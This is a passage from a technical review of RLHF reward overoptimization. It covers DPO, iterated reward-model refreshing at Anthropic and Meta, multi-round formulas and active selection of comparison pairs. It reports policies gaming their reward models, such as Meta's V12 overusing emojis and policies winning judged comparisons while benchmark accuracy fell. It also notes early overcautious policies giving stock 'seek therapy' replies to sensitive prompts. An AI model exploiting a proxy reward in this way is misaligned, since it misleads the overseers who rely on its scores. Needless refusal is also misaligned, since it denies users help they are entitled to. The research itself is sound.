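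Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every true score does no harm, because the ranking of responses stays the same. The paper also describes theoretical work on best-of-n and similar methods, where quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

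### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It uses the policy itself to calculate a reward for each response:

$$r(x, y) = b \, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the starting policy. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss on these rewards, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

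The smaller the constant $b$, the further the policy has to move from its starting point to predict a preference with a given confidence. In the formula, 73% confidence requires a reward gap of 1. If $b$ is 0.5, the policy must raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. If $b$ is 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can lead to overoptimization even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $b$ for each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones from the dataset. For all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as KL distance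 increased. With a small $b$, many policies were at their best after a quarter of the data and got worse as they trained on the rest. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula.

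Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, saw the same decline in a newer model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A gold reward model provided the labels and scored the results. With a small $b$, DPO and most of the modified versions they tested peaked after training on 30% to 40% of the data. Reweighting the old comparisons largely prevented the decline. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also describes DPO as prone to overoptimization after two or more passes through the data, and reports that a modified loss is less prone to it.

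DPO can go wrong because its loss depends only on responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain two comparisons of A and B, and each response won once. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that chooses each of them half the time therefore has the same loss as one that chooses each 1% of the time and C the other 98%, even though nobody has judged C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can shift probability to far more unjudged responses than in this example.

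Online feedback would add C to the data as soon as the policy began to produce it. Nguyen and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, methods that sample new responses during training also overoptimized, but lost less performance than methods that use only a fixed dataset.

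## Refreshing the reward model in rounds

Developers of language models often collect new comparisons in rounds, rather than continuously as in the Atari experiments. The reward model stays frozen while each policy trains, so a policy can still overoptimize before the round ends. How well this works depends on how much each batch of labels improves the reward model and how quickly the next policy comes to exploit the remaining errors.

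### What happens in a round

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues repeated these four steps about once a week for roughly five weeks:

1. They put their best current policies, which had 52 billion parameters, into a chat interface.
2. Crowdworkers, whom they had hired online, asked the policies for help with any text-based task. At each turn the crowdworkers saw two responses, chose the more helpful one and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.
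3. The researchers added these comparisons to all the earlier ones and trained new reward models on the combined data.
4. They trained new policies against the new reward models, and the best of these went into the chat interface.

Each new policy started from the same initial model, so the previous policy influenced it only through people's comparisons of the previous policy's responses.

Over the five weeks, the researchers collected 22,000 comparisons of the helpfulness of responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. This training tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and a reward model learns little from comparing two nearly identical responses. The researchers therefore deployed several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

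Fresh responses are valuable because training changes a policy so much. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, point out that in Anthropic's experiments the trained policy's responses became, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as likely as under the starting policy. People who compared only samples from the starting policy would therefore practically never have seen such responses.

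The reward model is also less accurate when both responses in a pair have high scores, as Bai and colleagues found. High-quality responses were rare in the early data, so the model had few examples to learn from. Two good responses also differ in subtler ways than a good one and a bad one, and their scores are closer together. New rounds supply the missing examples, but they can't make two good responses easier to tell apart.

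A round does not have to involve people. Dong and colleagues wanted a recipe that researchers with little money could reproduce, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to label each new batch. This kept the comparisons up to date with the policy's responses, but the same preference model labeled every batch, so any mistakes it made would have carried over from one round to the next.

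### Fresh labels against the same number of old ones

Every round adds labels, and the gold-model experiments showed that more labels reduce overoptimization even when all the labeled samples come from the starting policy. An improvement after several rounds could therefore come from the number of labels rather than their freshness. In Anthropic's first comparison, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the weekly rounds to one trained without them, but the preferred policy also had a dataset about 20% larger and better training settings.

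Bai and colleagues then ran a controlled test with two datasets of equal size. One contained about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the project's initial model. The other contained about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from a best-of-n stage (usually with n = 16 and an early reward model) and 15,000 from the weekly rounds. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and a policy against each reward model, using the same settings. Crowdworkers compared the two policies at several points in training and clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture.

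The number of labels can't explain this result, but several things besides freshness could. The crowdworkers changed over the course of the project, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably improved, so the later comparisons may have been labelled more carefully. The two policies were also trained on partly different prompts, because the researchers took some prompts from the comparisons. And only a third of the mixture came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the best-of-n responses may have supplied much of the benefit. The test is good evidence that a mixture of old and new comparisons is more useful than the same number of old ones, but weaker evidence about why.

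Comparisons from later stages were harder to predict. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of new comparisons of the initial model's responses, 70% of those from the best-of-n stage and 67% of those from the weekly rounds. It had trained on examples of all three kinds, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the decline.

Fresh labels also did not stop the reward model from overestimating the policy's improvement. Bai and colleagues used its scores to predict how strongly crowdworkers would prefer later versions of the final policy to earlier ones, and the predictions were much too high. A significant part of the error arose because the reward model had scored a single response at the end of a conversation written by other models, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policy. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' own conversations, the gap shrank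 but did not disappear.

Another problem came from how Anthropic collected its comparisons about harm. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two, so conversations tended to get worse as they went on. The data contained many examples of what a policy should avoid but few skilful replies to harmful requests. Earlier in the project, many policies learned to give the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as advice to seek therapy when a user expressed any displeasure. Collecting more comparisons this way would mostly have added more bad responses. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

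### Llama 2 and the growing number of near-ties

Meta used the same approach on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, report 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, and the final three supplied 45% of the total. The researchers collected new comparisons before each round of tuning to limit distribution shift.

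Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and rated the difference on a four-point scale. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs that they rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that the newer models more often produced two equally good responses. (The prompts changed too, because annotators began with simple ones and moved on to harder ones.)

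Near-ties are also the hardest pairs for a reward model to predict. The next table shows the accuracy of Meta's final helpfulness reward model on its helpfulness test set.

| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

A reward model's average accuracy can therefore fall without the model getting worse. This model would score 67.7% on a test set split evenly between near-ties and clear differences, and 61.2% if three-quarters were near-ties. The decline from 74% to 67% at Anthropic may have a similar cause.

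Later labels also took more work. The average length of a response together with the conversation before it grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, and annotators in the final weeks more often found no clear difference between responses. Even so, the reward models were still improving with each batch when data collection ended.

Meta used the comparisons to develop five successive versions of the chat model, V1 to V5. Until V4, the researchers selected responses with best-of-n sampling and fine-tuned the next version on them. From then on, they also used reinforcement learning.

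At first, each version learned only from responses by the one before it, and some skills got worse. V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues then included the best responses from all previous rounds. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

Meta's researchers also checked for overoptimization by scoring the chat models with a second reward model, trained on various public datasets. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and the researchers suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. This is encouraging, but it was not a controlled test because Meta did not train a comparable model without the updates. As with Anthropic's split-data test, the two reward models could also have shared blind spots.

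### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account. It describes 15 versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these versions after the public launch in July 2024. The aim was to increase engagement, which the researchers measured by breadth (how often users engaged at all during a test) and depth (how much the users who did engage used the product).

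Each cycle begins with conversations from real users and from Meta's own testers. Software filters the user conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators then compare responses in two ways. In static comparisons, they read an existing conversation and judge possible final responses. In interactive comparisons, they chat with a character and judge its responses after every turn.

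The team trains 70-billion-parameter reward models on these comparisons, then uses the reward models to train the next chat model. In a typical test, 10% of users get the new version for a week while another 10% keep the current one. Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Nie and colleagues also tested reward models from four points in late 2024 on four batches of comparisons. Each model had learned from every batch up to its date. The table gives the percentage of static comparisons that each model predicted correctly.

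| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model lost about 15 points on a batch from less than four weeks later. Every model scored between 55% and 62% on batches it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on it to between 72% and 75%, with little or no loss on older batches.

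Accuracy followed the same pattern on interactive comparisons but was lower. It was 50% to 55% on unseen batches, close to guessing, and 61% to 67% once the training data included the batch.

Changes in the policy explain only part of this drop. Users' interests may also have shifted from month to month, and the product was gaining new features such as image generation. Whatever the cause, a reward model that was a few weeks old predicted current preferences poorly.

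The December model was about equally accurate on all four batches, whereas accuracy at Anthropic had declined from batch to batch. One possible reason is that Meta did not always compare two responses from its newest model. Some responses came from a pool of different models, and some were rewrites that followed instructions from experts, so the pairs may not have become more alike over time.

The percentages probably also understate how much the reward models learned, because individual annotators are inconsistent. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. When one randomly chosen annotator's judgment counted as correct, training on new labels raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

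Refreshing the reward model repeatedly did not prevent overoptimization. On real users' conversations, the reward model scored responses from the twelfth version, V12, above those from the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On testers' conversations, V12 won only 43.7% of the time. When Meta gave V12 to users, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. V12 also used far more emojis than most versions. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model into behaviour that the reward model could not score reliably.

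Since then, the team has treated a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims to keep the reward-model win rate near 60% and always below 65%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement grew again. The limit is sensible, but it is only a rule of thumb because it is based on one failure among eight releases. It works by shortening each round, much like stopping training early, and does not improve the reward model.

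In another experiment, Nie and colleagues tested the freshness of the prompts instead of the labels. They trained two policies from the same starting point, one on conversations from the latest model's users and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. A conversation's history includes the model's own earlier replies, so old conversations may train a policy for situations that it no longer creates.

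New comparisons can also target a known fault. The characters often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and the reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. Nie and colleagues collected extra comparisons to correct this bias, and also built new training examples from failures in real conversations. On a difficult test set, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new comparisons.

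### A formula for several rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to several rounds. Suppose a policy travels a total distance $d$ from its starting point, divided into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL distance. Each round covers $d/k$ and, by the single-round formula, adds

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

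to the gold score. The total for $k$ rounds is therefore

$$R = d\left(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k\right)$$

After $k$ rounds, the gold score is $\beta d \ln k$ higher than after a single round covering the same total distance $d$. In the earlier example, with $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.3, the gold score in a single round peaked at 3.1, at a distance of 10.3. Over the same distance, the score is 5.2 with two rounds and 7.4 with four.

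With more rounds the policy can also travel further before its score falls. The best plan is to end each round at its own peak, which the single-round formula puts at a distance of $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The total distance and the best gold score are then

$$d_{\text{best}} = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{best}} = k\,\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The best score is proportional to the number of rounds, so twice as many rounds would give twice the improvement.

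| Rounds | Best total distance | KL distance | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 425 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 1,700 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 103 | 10,600 | 30.9 |

This can't continue for long. One unit is a standard deviation of the gold model's scores, so ten rounds would raise the average response 31 standard deviations above the starting policy's average. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of a million responses from the starting policy would be only about 5 standard deviations above that average.

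A more basic flaw in the formula is that, even over a fixed distance, the predicted score grows without limit as the rounds become shorter and more numerous. The single-round curve is infinitely steep at its start, and every new round begins there again. Gao and colleagues recognised that the curve must break down at very short distances and that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, but they didn't know what that number was.

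They also assumed, for simplicity, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. In practice, the growing pool of labels should make later reward models better, while the comparisons become harder to judge, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. A second simplification is that new rounds recover none of the gain lost to random noise in the reward model, which Gao and colleagues associate with $\alpha$. The formula implies this because its extra term contains only $\beta$.

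The other assumption is that the distances covered in different rounds add up. This requires each policy to start where the last one stopped and keep moving in much the same direction. Anthropic and the Llama 2 team went back to an earlier model at the start of each round, so their distances did not accumulate. Any benefit from repeated rounds had to come from better reward models, meaning changes in the two constants that the formula holds fixed.

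### Four simulated rounds

Gao and colleagues left experiments with several rounds to later researchers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran some with small language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the labels.

The researchers wanted to know what a developer should carry over from one round to the next. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated every version of the experiment with eight random seeds, except one that they repeated with four.

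| What to carry over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All labels so far, the newest 1,000, or a sample from all rounds that kept the total constant | All labels worked best |
| Reward models | The newest, the average or lowest score from all of them, or a single model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Policy | Restart from the fine-tuned model, continue from the last policy, or start from a blend of earlier policies | Restarting was safest |

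In the best arrangement, which pooled all the labels and restarted the policy each time, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round. After one round, a policy that moved beyond a KL distance of about 200 overoptimized so much that its gold score fell below zero. After four rounds, policies could move that far and still have positive gold scores.

When the reward model learned from only the newest 1,000 labels, the policy also did better in the fourth round than in the first. Each of those reward models had the same number of labels, so the improvement must have come from which responses the gold model had compared. This supports Anthropic's result, and better annotators can't explain the improvement because a program supplied every label.

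Wolf and colleagues found that a sample of labels from all rounds worked slightly better than the newest labels alone. This fits with the robot experiments of McKinney and colleagues, where reward models that had seen mostly skilled behaviour gave little guidance to policies that were just starting to learn. A policy that restarts each round goes through that early stage again, so the older comparisons may still be useful.

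Pooling all the labels worked better still, but at least part of its advantage probably came from having more labels, 4,000 by the fourth round instead of 1,000. None of the arrangements collected all 4,000 labels from the starting policy, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit of pooling came from spreading the labels over several rounds. With pooling, each reward model also takes more compute to train than the last.

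Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every arrangement. Average scores hid part of the problem. When the researchers compared the full range of proxy and gold scores, the difference between them grew again at large KL distances in every round, most rapidly in the first. The reward models had improved mainly on the kinds of responses they had seen, and a policy that moved far enough could still produce other kinds.

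When the reward models were small, combining models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the labels. By the fourth round, averaging the larger models' scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the labels.

The choice of starting policy made a large difference. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was getting new labels. Wolf and colleagues suggest that long training had left these policies with too little variety in their responses. If a policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer, training has few better alternatives to reinforce, even with a better reward model.

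Starting from a blend of earlier policies worked better, with steady improvement on average, but it could not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong. Restarting avoids this problem because damage to one policy doesn't carry over to the next, but each new policy has to regain the progress the previous one had made. Wolf and colleagues think that blending might catch up with restarting over more rounds, especially with larger reward models.

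This makes the growth in Gao's formula even less likely in practice. The formula describes a policy that continues from one round to the next, which was the least successful approach in these experiments.

However, the models were far smaller than Anthropic's or Meta's, and the first reward model was trained on only 1,000 labels, half the number Gao's proxies needed before they learned much. Rounds may look especially helpful when the first reward model is that poor. Improvement could also level off at a different point with larger models or human labels.

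There is no general guarantee that repeated rounds will settle down. Wolf and colleagues connect this problem to performative prediction, a theory of predictive models whose use changes the data they later have to predict. A reward model is stable if developers can train a policy against it, retrain the reward model on that policy's responses, and get the same reward model back. Repeated retraining reliably produces a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's behaviour.

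Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition, because the policy concentrates on whatever scores highest. In the table-clearing example, after people corrected the score for sweeping, the robot would have switched entirely to carrying plates one at a time if the predicted reward for carrying a stack had been 0.7 lower.

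## Choosing what to ask, and updating after every batch

Training in rounds wastes some human effort. Many comparisons only confirm what the reward model would have predicted, and a policy can train for a whole round before anyone sees what it has learned. Developers can try to get more from each judgment by changing when they ask for it or by choosing more carefully which pair to ask about. Better timing has helped fairly consistently, but more careful selection has had mixed results.

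### When to ask

In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on its first 500 comparisons before the agent began to learn. Otherwise the agent might have picked up a bad policy from meaningless early scores and never recovered. From then on, they asked for labels at a falling rate. After $T$ steps of training, the rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

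Adding up this rate over time gives the share of the remaining labels that had arrived by each point.

| Steps of training | Labelling rate compared with the start | Share of labels collected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 million | 1/2 | 29% |
| 25 million | 1/6 | 75% |
| 50 million | 1/11 | 100% |

The schedule is a compromise because the agent needs a good reward model from the start but keeps reaching new situations, so the labelling can't stop. In the robot experiments, labelling was concentrated even more at the start. A quarter of the comparisons were of an untrained agent's behaviour, and the labelling rate halved after 2 million steps.

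Christiano and colleagues compared this schedule only with collecting every label at the start, which failed in Pong. Their results support labelling throughout training, but they don't show that this schedule is the best.

### Asking where networks disagree

If a reward model already gives a 97% chance that a person will choose one clip over another, the person's answer will usually improve the model very little. A prediction close to 50% may mean that the model needs more labels, or that the pair really is a tie, which another answer won't change. Training several reward models on different samples of the labels can help to tell these two cases apart. The table shows invented predictions from three such models.

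| Pair of Pong clips | Predicted chance that a person prefers the first | Variance | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point won and a point lost | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.002 | Low, because the networks agree on the winner |
| Two nearly identical rallies | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | Low, because the networks agree that it is a tie |
| An unfamiliar shot and an ordinary one | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.107 | High, because at least two networks are wrong |

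Christiano and colleagues used their ensemble in this way. Their software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three networks' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, since a developer would ideally choose pairs by how much the answers would improve the agent. On some tasks, agents did better when the software chose pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues went back to random choice a year later.

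One possible reason for these results is that three networks give only a rough estimate of uncertainty. Another is that the pairs with the highest variance may resemble each other, in which case ten answers provide little more information than one.

### Updating after every 64 choices

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to improve both the choice of what to ask and the timing of updates. They trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, science and many other subjects. For each prompt, a simulated rater chose between two responses. The choices arrived in batches of 64, and the researchers compared four ways of using them.

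| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | When the models learn from the choices | Responses that the rater compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the choices | A random pair |
| Periodic | The policy from the last round | Every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices | A random pair |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch | A random pair from 16 responses |
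| Information-directed | The current policy | After every batch | The most uncertain pair from 16 responses |

The periodic algorithm works in rounds, like those at Anthropic and Meta. Shorter rounds improve it, but each round trains a new reward model and a new policy from their initial versions, so shortening them soon takes too much computation. The online algorithm avoids this by making small adjustments to the existing models. Over 200,000 choices, it updates them 3,125 times, while the periodic algorithm completes about eight rounds.

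The offline algorithm had some protection against overoptimization, because the software saved the policy at regular intervals during training and kept the version with the highest win rate on test prompts.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with their online algorithm. With the reward model, the policy learned after each batch from the 64 labelled pairs, other responses to the same prompts, and responses to 64 new prompts that had no labels.

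### How 100 small networks measure uncertainty

A hundred separate reward models with 9 billion parameters each would require far too much computing power. Asghari and colleagues instead used one large network to turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and added 100 small networks, called heads, that each produce a score from that list. Another head supplies the main estimate of the reward. The additions increased the number of parameters by well under 5%.

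Each of the 100 heads combines a fixed random network with one trained on the rater's choices. During training, the second network learns to compensate for the first on familiar kinds of responses, so the heads make similar predictions. Their predictions differ more on unfamiliar responses, where no choices have corrected the random differences.

The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 pairs. For every pair, the software calculates 100 predictions of which response the rater will prefer, and it sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. This is the 2017 method with many more networks, each of which takes much less compute.

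One prompt was to classify a comment about getting water from food as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice in the first pair would show only which wording they like, while a choice in the second shows which answer they think is right.

### The nudge that stopped performance from collapsing

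The signal used to train the policy is the predicted probability that one response beats another, minus one half. If the reward model gives response A a 73% chance of beating response B, the signal is +0.23 for A and −0.23 for B. Training then makes A more likely and B less likely. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A hypothetical nudge of 0.05 would change the signals to +0.28 and −0.18.

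Without the nudge, the online policy improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers could avoid the collapse by going back to an earlier saved version or making smaller updates, but both produced worse policies than the nudge did.

A likely explanation is that the probability taken from B can go to text nobody has judged, as in the DPO example with three responses. The nudge makes the upward push stronger than the downward one, so training favours responses the policy already writes.

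This policy collapsed even though it was getting new labels on its current responses after every 64 choices, far more often than in any of the projects that worked in rounds. Wolf and colleagues had seen a milder version of this, in which policies that continued from one round to the next got worse despite new labels. Fresh labels can correct a reward model's errors, but they don't stabilize the algorithm that trains the policy.

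### A tenfold saving and a projected thousandfold one

Asghari and colleagues measured how often each trained policy's response would beat the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from the whole method, including the frequent updates and the nudge. Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of it, since online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training.

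The paper also projects that the saving would reach a factor of 1,000 at a million choices. To get this number, the researchers fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate:

$$w(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of choices, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated separately for each algorithm. The win rate climbs towards 100% as $n$ grows, and a larger $b$ means that it climbs faster. Setting the two algorithms' win rates equal gives the number of choices that offline training would need:

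$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{b / b_{\text{offline}}}$$

If the saving is a factor of about 10 at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million, then $b$ is about 2.2 times $b_{\text{offline}}$. The saving would grow about fifteenfold with each tenfold increase in choices.

Unlike the measured tenfold saving, the thousandfold saving is a guess about how two curves will continue. Nobody trained a model on a million choices, or on the billion that offline training would supposedly need to match it. With only 200,000 training prompts, the offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond the data, so small errors matter a great deal. If the saving at 20,000 choices stays at 10 but $b_{\text{offline}}$ is 10% higher or lower, the projected saving at a million becomes roughly 460 or 2,600. The formula also assumes that offline training never stops improving, although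 its reward model is trained only on the starting policy's responses.

A simulator made all of these choices in place of people. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both responses, and the software then picked a winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The simulated rater therefore made mistakes, but they followed exactly the formula that the reward model in training assumes. Human mistakes fit that formula less closely, and people may find the most uncertain pairs unusually hard to judge. The same simulator also decided the final win rates, so the experiment measures how quickly a policy learns the simulator's preferences.

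Using real people would also be slower, because training would have to wait for them to finish each batch. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes more than 300 updates. The paper deliberately omits some details needed to reproduce it.

### What makes a pair informative

An alternative to choosing pairs by disagreement between networks comes from the statistics of experimental design, which Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) applied in *Reviving The Classics*. In their approach, the information in a comparison depends on how much the responses differ in the features that the reward model uses, and on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 when the responses are evenly matched, 0.09 when $p$ is 90% and only about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. They give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which tells you little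 about either player.

Their preferred method, D-optimal design, selects the whole batch of pairs whose answers, taken together, should most narrow down the weights in the reward model's last layer. This tends to prevent a batch from repeating the same kind of question many times.

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing reward models to supply the labels. D-optimal design and a variant that takes past labels into account ranked responses most accurately and gave the steadiest results. Batches ranged from 125 to 1,000 comparisons, and both methods worked better with smaller ones. All the methods became more efficient when a comparison could pair responses to different prompts. Such comparisons might also help put scores for poems and computer programs on a common scale, which they lacked in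 the earlier example.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that standard designs account for how uncertain a score gap is but not for whether its sign is known. Suppose one pair's gap is between 1 and 4, and another's is between −0.3 and 0.5. The first gap is more uncertain, but it is certainly positive, so the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second pair. Their methods learned more than earlier methods did from the same number of labels, on both real and synthetic data.

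Near-ties take many answers to settle, though. If people prefer one response 55% of the time, it takes about 380 answers to show with 95% confidence that the pair isn't a tie, assuming answers about other pairs don't help. At 73%, it takes about 18. Settling a near-tie may also do little to improve the policy, since the two responses are about equally good.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) got its best results from the opposite kind of pair. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection method picked two, and an AI judge decided which was better. The researchers used these pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

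| How the method chose pairs | Fine-tuned model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Highest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Probable best against probable worst, with some randomness (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| A large model against a small one, with no judging (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

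With the two methods that select for large gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs. Selection reduced the data needed for reward models much less, as they took about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset.

Which pair to label therefore seems to depend on what the label is for. DPO learns from the contrast between a good response and a bad one, so a clear difference helps. A reward model also has to rank responses of similar quality, and random pairs already give it useful variety. The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on fine-tuning scores alone. DeltaQwen's policy scored highest, even though the method uses no judgments and always labels the larger model's response as better.

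### When random pairs are good enough

Melikidze and colleagues chose from the responses of many different models. Selection may matter less when the policy writes its own responses during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with online DPO on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection method picked the prompts where the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, it had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the current policy's responses are already informative enough.

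Selection did help one fragile model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for harmlessness. It lost an average of 10 or 12 percentage points on general benchmarks, depending on the judge, when trained on random pairs, because some runs went badly wrong. It lost almost nothing when trained on selected pairs.

Oh and colleagues also found that some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting version while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. These policies were getting new labels throughout, but from a small, weak judge.

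Another approach is to encourage the policy to write responses that make useful comparisons. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recorded the kinds of differences that past comparisons had covered and gave the policy a bonus for responses that differed in other ways. The bonus for a given kind of difference is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ comparisons, so after 100 comparisons it is about a tenth of what it was after one.

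The benefit was small when a reward model supplied the labels. After three rounds, the policy won 74.1% of comparisons with its starting version, compared with 72.5% for ordinary DPO and 73.2% for the best competing exploration method. The gain was larger in programming, where software tests supplied the labels. The policy solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5% for DPO.

These modest gains may be consistent with the tenfold saving at DeepMind. Asghari and colleagues calculated that saving relative to offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues compared selected pairs with random ones from a policy that was already training online. Oh's method also didn't measure disagreement between reward models. Most of the saving may come from asking about the current policy's responses, with selection adding something when the estimate of uncertainty is good.

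### Sending people only the doubtful labels

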